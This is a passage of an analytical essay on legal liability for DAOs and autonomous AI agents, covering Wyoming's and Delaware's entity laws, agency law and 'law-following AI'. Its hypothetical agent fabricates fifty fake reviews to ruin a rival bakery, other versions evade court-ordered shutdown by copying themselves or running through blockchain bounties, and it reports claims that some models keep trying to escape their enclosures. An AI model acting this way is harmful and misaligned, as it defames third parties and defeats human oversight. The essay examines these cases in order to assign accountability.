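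The Wyoming Legislature added a nonprofit form in its *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (DUNA, 2024). The association must have at least a hundred members. It may earn profits and pay members reasonably for services, including voting, but it can't pay dividends. It is a separate entity in contract and tort, and nobody is liable for its debts merely for being a member. The obligation of good faith applies here too. This form might suit Lido, but not The LAO or the forty drone owners, who want to share their profits.

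The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the bill through its arm a16z crypto, Fortune (2024) reported. The firm was also one of the investors that Samuels had sued over Lido. Wyoming revised the act again, with changes effective July 2026, mainly to align it with the state's older law on nonprofit associations, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* (2026). Alabama has adopted a similar law, which was expected to take effect in October 2026, according to The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities*.

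### The outsider who never agreed

Private ordering, the freedom to set one's own rules, depends on consent. The forty members chose their terms, and the restaurants could have negotiated or gone elsewhere, but the cyclist, who was on her way home, had agreed to nothing. Wright acknowledges more than once that the contractarian argument makes an exception for harm to third parties, but he never applies that exception to limited liability.

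Contractarians also rely on markets to discourage bad terms, since investors will pay less for shares that treat them unfairly. Wright doubts that this works well yet for novel tokens, whose buyers may not understand the code. In the cyclist's case, the market rewards a term that is bad for her, because limited liability makes the drone DAO's tokens more valuable by leaving her, rather than the buyer, with the risk of a large accident.

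This is an old complaint about companies in general. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, whose later work Wright cites on why firms need the law, argued in 1991 that shareholders should pay a company's accident victims in proportion to their holdings. Under that rule, the forty members would owe $100,000 each, and the dentist would not be liable for the rest. Lawmakers could also require insurance as a condition of limited liability. Wright does not discuss either option in his essay.

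Wright could best reply that the cyclist's rights against a partnership may be worth little. A wrapper gives her a named defendant and assets that a court can reach. Wyoming also requires a DAO LLC to keep a registered agent in the state, on whom she can serve her lawsuit. If she has an even chance of getting at an unregistered DAO's $1 million and can find members with $300,000 between them, she can expect about $800,000, less than the $1 million an LLC might pay. But if the dentist has $4 million, the partnership is far better for the cyclist. The reply is therefore strongest for DAOs whose members are poor or hidden, and weakest for those with wealthy, well-known investors, whom Wright hopes limited liability will attract.

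It also assumes that the $1 million will still be there. Many DAOs let members withdraw their share at any time. Wright presents this feature, known as "rage quitting", as protection for members. After the accident, the drone owners could empty the treasury before the cyclist leaves hospital. LLC law generally forbids payouts that leave a company unable to meet its debts, and a court can order members to return them, but the court would first have to identify the members.

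## What the arguments imply for AI agents

In their 2015 paper, Wright and De Filippi foresaw devices that make contracts with one another, property managed by AI, and DAOs that change their own behaviour through evolutionary algorithms, which try out many variants of a program and keep those that do best. Such a DAO would differ from Depot, whose rules stay as the programmer left them. It would also make the paper's foreseeability test for creators harder to apply, because the creator of a program that rewrites itself may have little idea what it will be doing in a year. Wright and De Filippi's 2018 book also discusses autonomous devices, and Quintais and colleagues criticised that discussion for starting from legal personhood.

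### What Wright has said since

Most of Wright's recent remarks on AI come from NET Society, a podcast he hosts with a colleague and two crypto investors. The conversations are informal and mostly about technology and markets. He doesn't seem to have published a developed view of who should be responsible for harm caused by an AI agent. But his remarks do show how he expects agents to develop, and his company builds agents.

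In June 2025 Wright described ADIN, Tribute Labs' tool for choosing start-up investments. It reads a company's pitch, searches for more information, writes a report and estimates the company's value. Five agents with different investing styles then vote on whether to back the company, and ADIN recommends a sum. Wright expected such agents to become "increasingly autonomous" and to have opinions of their own. His colleague Priyanka Desai said in the same episode that autonomy was what DAOs had been missing. In ADIN, programs do the voting that members do in a participatory DAO. That would eliminate voter apathy, but it would also remove the people Wright was relying on in 2021 to notice that the code had gone wrong.

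In an early 2026 episode of NET Society, Wright said that agents were starting to do things nobody had initially told them to do, and would want to pay one another. He thought blockchains suited this, and mentioned the payment protocol x402 and an Ethereum standard, 8004, under which an agent can register itself with a wallet and build up a reputation. His co-host Chris Furlong objected that Wright had gone straight from agents that act on nobody's instructions to a payment system that people wanted to instruct them to use. A register of agents might also help with liability, though Wright didn't make that connection. A victim could use it to find the wallet of the agent that harmed her, but not necessarily the person to sue.

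His forecasts have since grown bolder. In May 2026, he included "autonomous micro-enterprises" and "self-sovereign AI" in his predictions for 2035 and 2040, according to the show notes of NET Society. That October, he and Furlong asked whether organisations run by agents could deliver what DAOs had originally promised, according to the notes for a later episode. Such organisations sound closer to the algorithmic DAO than to the member-run kind he favoured in 2021, though predicting them does not mean he recommends them.

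### Two kinds of autonomy

In *When operational autonomy of blockchains meets decisional autonomy of AI*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, De Filippi and Fannizadeh (2025) distinguished the operational autonomy that smart contracts provide from the decisional autonomy that comes from AI. Roughly, a program has operational autonomy if nobody can stop it and decisional autonomy if it chooses its own actions.

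Depot has only operational autonomy. An assistant that reads a company's email and decides how to answer has only decisional autonomy, because the company can close its account at any time. In a case involving Depot, a judge may know exactly what should happen but find nobody who can do it. If the email assistant causes harm, everyone involved is easy to find, but none of them chose the harmful act. Wright's arguments from 2015 are mostly about the first problem.

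De Filippi and Fannizadeh were interested in systems that combine blockchains and AI, such as a blockchain system that relies on an AI model for its decisions, or a DAO that an AI governs. These are hard to build because running a large AI model on every computer in Ethereum's network would be far too expensive. A smart contract can hold the money and enforce some rules, but the model has to run on ordinary computers outside the network.

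Seth Goldstein, a guest on NET Society in September 2025, described such a hybrid. A smart contract committed Abraham, an AI artist, to making a new work every day except Saturday for thirteen years. But Goldstein thought people overemphasized autonomy, and he expected humans to stay involved for a long time. He had also lent money to another agent, which repaid him ten days later with two or three dollars of interest, and he admitted that he had helped it do so. An agent that seems to run its own finances may have a person helping it, and a victim's lawyer would want to look for that person first.

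### Three versions of one agent

Suppose Marta starts a catering business and tells an AI agent to win more orders. The agent works out that a rival bakery gets most of the town's weddings. Although nobody told it to lie, it posts fifty convincing fake reviews about rats in the bakery's kitchen, and the bakery loses $200,000.

In the first version, Marta rents the agent from a large software company. Very little of the 2015 pessimism applies, because the bakery knows whom to sue, Marta's business and the software company both have bank accounts, and the company can switch the agent off the same afternoon. Marta also resembles an employer much more than Depot's hosts did, because she set the task, takes the profit and can dismiss the agent. She and the software company can still dispute foreseeability. She can argue that no reasonable person expects a catering assistant to make up a story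 about rats, and the company can argue that it trained the agent not to lie. Both arguments get weaker each time newspapers report an agent doing something similar.

In the second version there is no Marta, and a programmer with a pseudonym gives the agent its own wallet and disappears. The agent pays for a rented server and an AI model out of its commissions, so it satisfies the 2015 paper's condition of self-sufficiency. The objection about untraceable creators now applies, and so does the one about users, since the caterers who get orders through the agent don't control it. But a court can still stop the agent fairly easily, by ordering the hosting company to shut down the server or the model's provider to refuse its requests, unless the agent has already copied itself elsewhere.

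Its money is harder to reach, because only someone with the wallet's secret key can move the funds, and that key may be on a server the court has just shut down. Wright expects agents to deal in stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value such as one dollar, and the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze them at a particular address. If he is right, the bakery can serve a court order on the issuer. Depot's clinic had no such option, because ether has no issuer who can freeze it.

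The third version keeps its funds and operating rules in smart contracts that nobody can change. The contracts pay a bounty to whoever runs the model and sends back its next decision, so if one server is shut down, another can take over and collect the bounty. If anyone can download the model, no provider can cut it off either. All the 2015 objections apply to this version, as does the first version's foreseeability problem.

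This version is also the hardest to build. The contracts would need a way to check that a computer claiming the bounty had run the model, rather than returned an answer that sent the treasury's funds to its owner's wallet. Like Depot, it would go idle if its customers left. An engineer might not dismiss it, but a bakery with a lawsuit today is far more likely to face someone like Marta.

### A company for the agent

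The bakery has no one to sue over agents of the second and third kind, and some lawyers think a company could solve this problem. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued from 2014 onwards that LLC law might already allow this. One person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. On this account, the program controls a legal person, which for most practical purposes is equivalent to being one.

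Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some period, often ninety days. Bayern thought that an operating agreement could override some of these provisions and that, if not, two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputed this reading, arguing in part that legislatures had never meant to let software run companies alone. Wyoming requires human control of its DAO companies, so software cannot run them alone.

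Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. He doubted that governments would prevent such companies from forming, because governments compete for registration fees. Wright's 2021 essay describes the same competition as the source of the flexibility that DAOs need.

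Some signs suggest that LoPucki was right about the competition. MyDAO, a company that appears on Just DAO It!'s *Coordination Without Subordination*, offers Marshall Islands entities to AI agents as well as DAOs. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists a Financial Times article about Argentina under President Javier Milei inviting AI "to free itself", alongside another that opposes personhood for agents. Idaho, however, barred AI from legal personhood in 2022.

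Delaware, the leading state for American companies, has a more cautious plan. In 2023, John Nay and Daniel Gervais argued in *Science* that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) sets out a form for such companies, the "artificial intelligence company". Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the state's Secretary of State. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the project, so he has a business interest in the law he is helping to design, as Wright did in Wyoming.

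An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs. The company could own property, take on obligations, sue and be sued, and would have to keep a log of its activities. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would owe the company's debts only if it neglected that duty or used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

Such companies could operate only inside a supervised trial. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide whom to admit. Each company would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity without the state's endorsement, when the test ends and how to complain. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The companies could not engage in banking, and consumer-protection and criminal law would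 apply to them in full. The programme would expire after thirty months. In July this was still a proposal, and the state's General Assembly would consider permanent legislation based on the trial's results.

If the committee had admitted Marta's agent with $50,000 of capital, the bakery would have received $50,000 and a log that might make its case easy to prove. Marta would owe nothing more, though without the new company she might have owed the full $200,000. The warnings would have helped the bakery no more than they helped the cyclist. Getting $50,000 from a named defendant would be much better than having a claim against the programmer who vanished, but someone who wants to vanish is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

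The form would therefore mostly attract people whom victims could already sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that such businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure if the United States offers them no accountable legal form. That is plausible for some of them, and a business that needs a lease or an insurer has reasons to prefer Delaware. Whether the bargain is good for bystanders depends almost entirely on how much capital the committee requires, and the proposal gives no figure.

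In *What Happens Once You Give AI Agents Legal Identity* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib examine the consequences of that step. Peter Salib is interested in the subject more because of safety than commerce. In work he discusses in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems able to own property, make contracts and sue would have something to lose, and so less reason to turn against people.

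That argument works only if the agent lasts long enough to bear the loss. If Marta's agent is one of ten thousand copies of the same model, it is unclear whether a penalty should fall on that copy, on all of them, or on the version that replaces them next month. Placing the agent inside a company would settle this legally, because the penalty would fall on the company's assets, but it would not guarantee that the program changes its behaviour. Delaware's log and capital rules could still be useful, because they help the bakery even if nothing deters the agent.

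### People who answer for their agents

Others would leave AI agents without any legal status and make people answer for them. The obvious starting point is agency law, which binds people to what their appointed agents do within their authority. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in a Lawfare podcast for using it to ensure that somebody is accountable when AI causes harm. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours agency law. It would have judges or arbitrators in a new kind of venue adapt that law case by case, on the grounds that nobody could design a complete set of rules in advance.

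Agency law doesn't fit software perfectly, because a legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The difference may not matter much to the bakery, which would hold Marta responsible rather than the software in either case.

Air Canada tried the opposite argument after its website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer. Although the sum was small and the tribunal handles only minor claims, it didn't seem to find the question difficult.

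Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, including those about causation and foreseeability, so Marta could still argue in a Californian court that she had no reason to expect what the agent did. The statute is also of little use against the programmer who vanished, because removing a defence helps the bakery only once it has found someone to sue.

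Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents neither need nor should have legal personhood. They stress that an agent usually acts through other companies' software, and those companies can limit what it does. A review site can demand proof of purchase, and a payment company can require a person's approval above a certain sum. These companies resemble the intermediaries that Wright and De Filippi list as possible targets of government regulation, but they have their own reasons to act. Relying on them works well for the first version of the agent and tolerably for the second, and even the third would have needed somebody's website to post its reviews.

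### Agents that follow the law

Nobody in this debate thinks compensation is enough, since the bakery would rather have kept its customers. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users ask for them. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and indifferent to the law. They also suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. This would set a legal standard for the agent's own conduct while people remained liable.

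Wright's idea of embedding law in code has the same goal but uses a different method. A smart contract can stop Marta's agent from spending more than $500 a day or paying anyone outside an approved list, and no one can get an exception by arguing for one. But it can't determine whether a sentence about rats is false, and defamation and negligence depend on judgments of that kind. An AI model can at least attempt those judgments, though it can get them wrong, and someone may be able to manipulate it.

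Wright came close to this contrast in a spring 2026 episode of NET Society. Engineers who keep agents inside a secure enclosure had told him that some models were constantly trying to get out. He compared the agents to children testing their parents' rules, and thought a blockchain would be a good place for them because its rules are so hard to break. But Ethereum's rules govern only what happens on the blockchain, and the fifty reviews would have gone up on an ordinary website. The rigidity of the blockchain also kept anyone from repairing Depot.

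The two methods can work together, with hard limits on an agent's money and trained judgment about everything else. They differ on who makes the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors want agents to obey laws that people have made. In January 2026 Wright predicted on NET Society that AI systems would settle small disputes first and larger ones later, and would eventually write rules tailored to each person's circumstances, while elected officials looked after the algorithm. "I don't know if I'm fully advocating for it," he added. An agent's obedience to the law is a much weaker safeguard if another AI system writes that law. Wright has not said how the people looking after that system would notice a bad rule, or how quickly they could repeal it.
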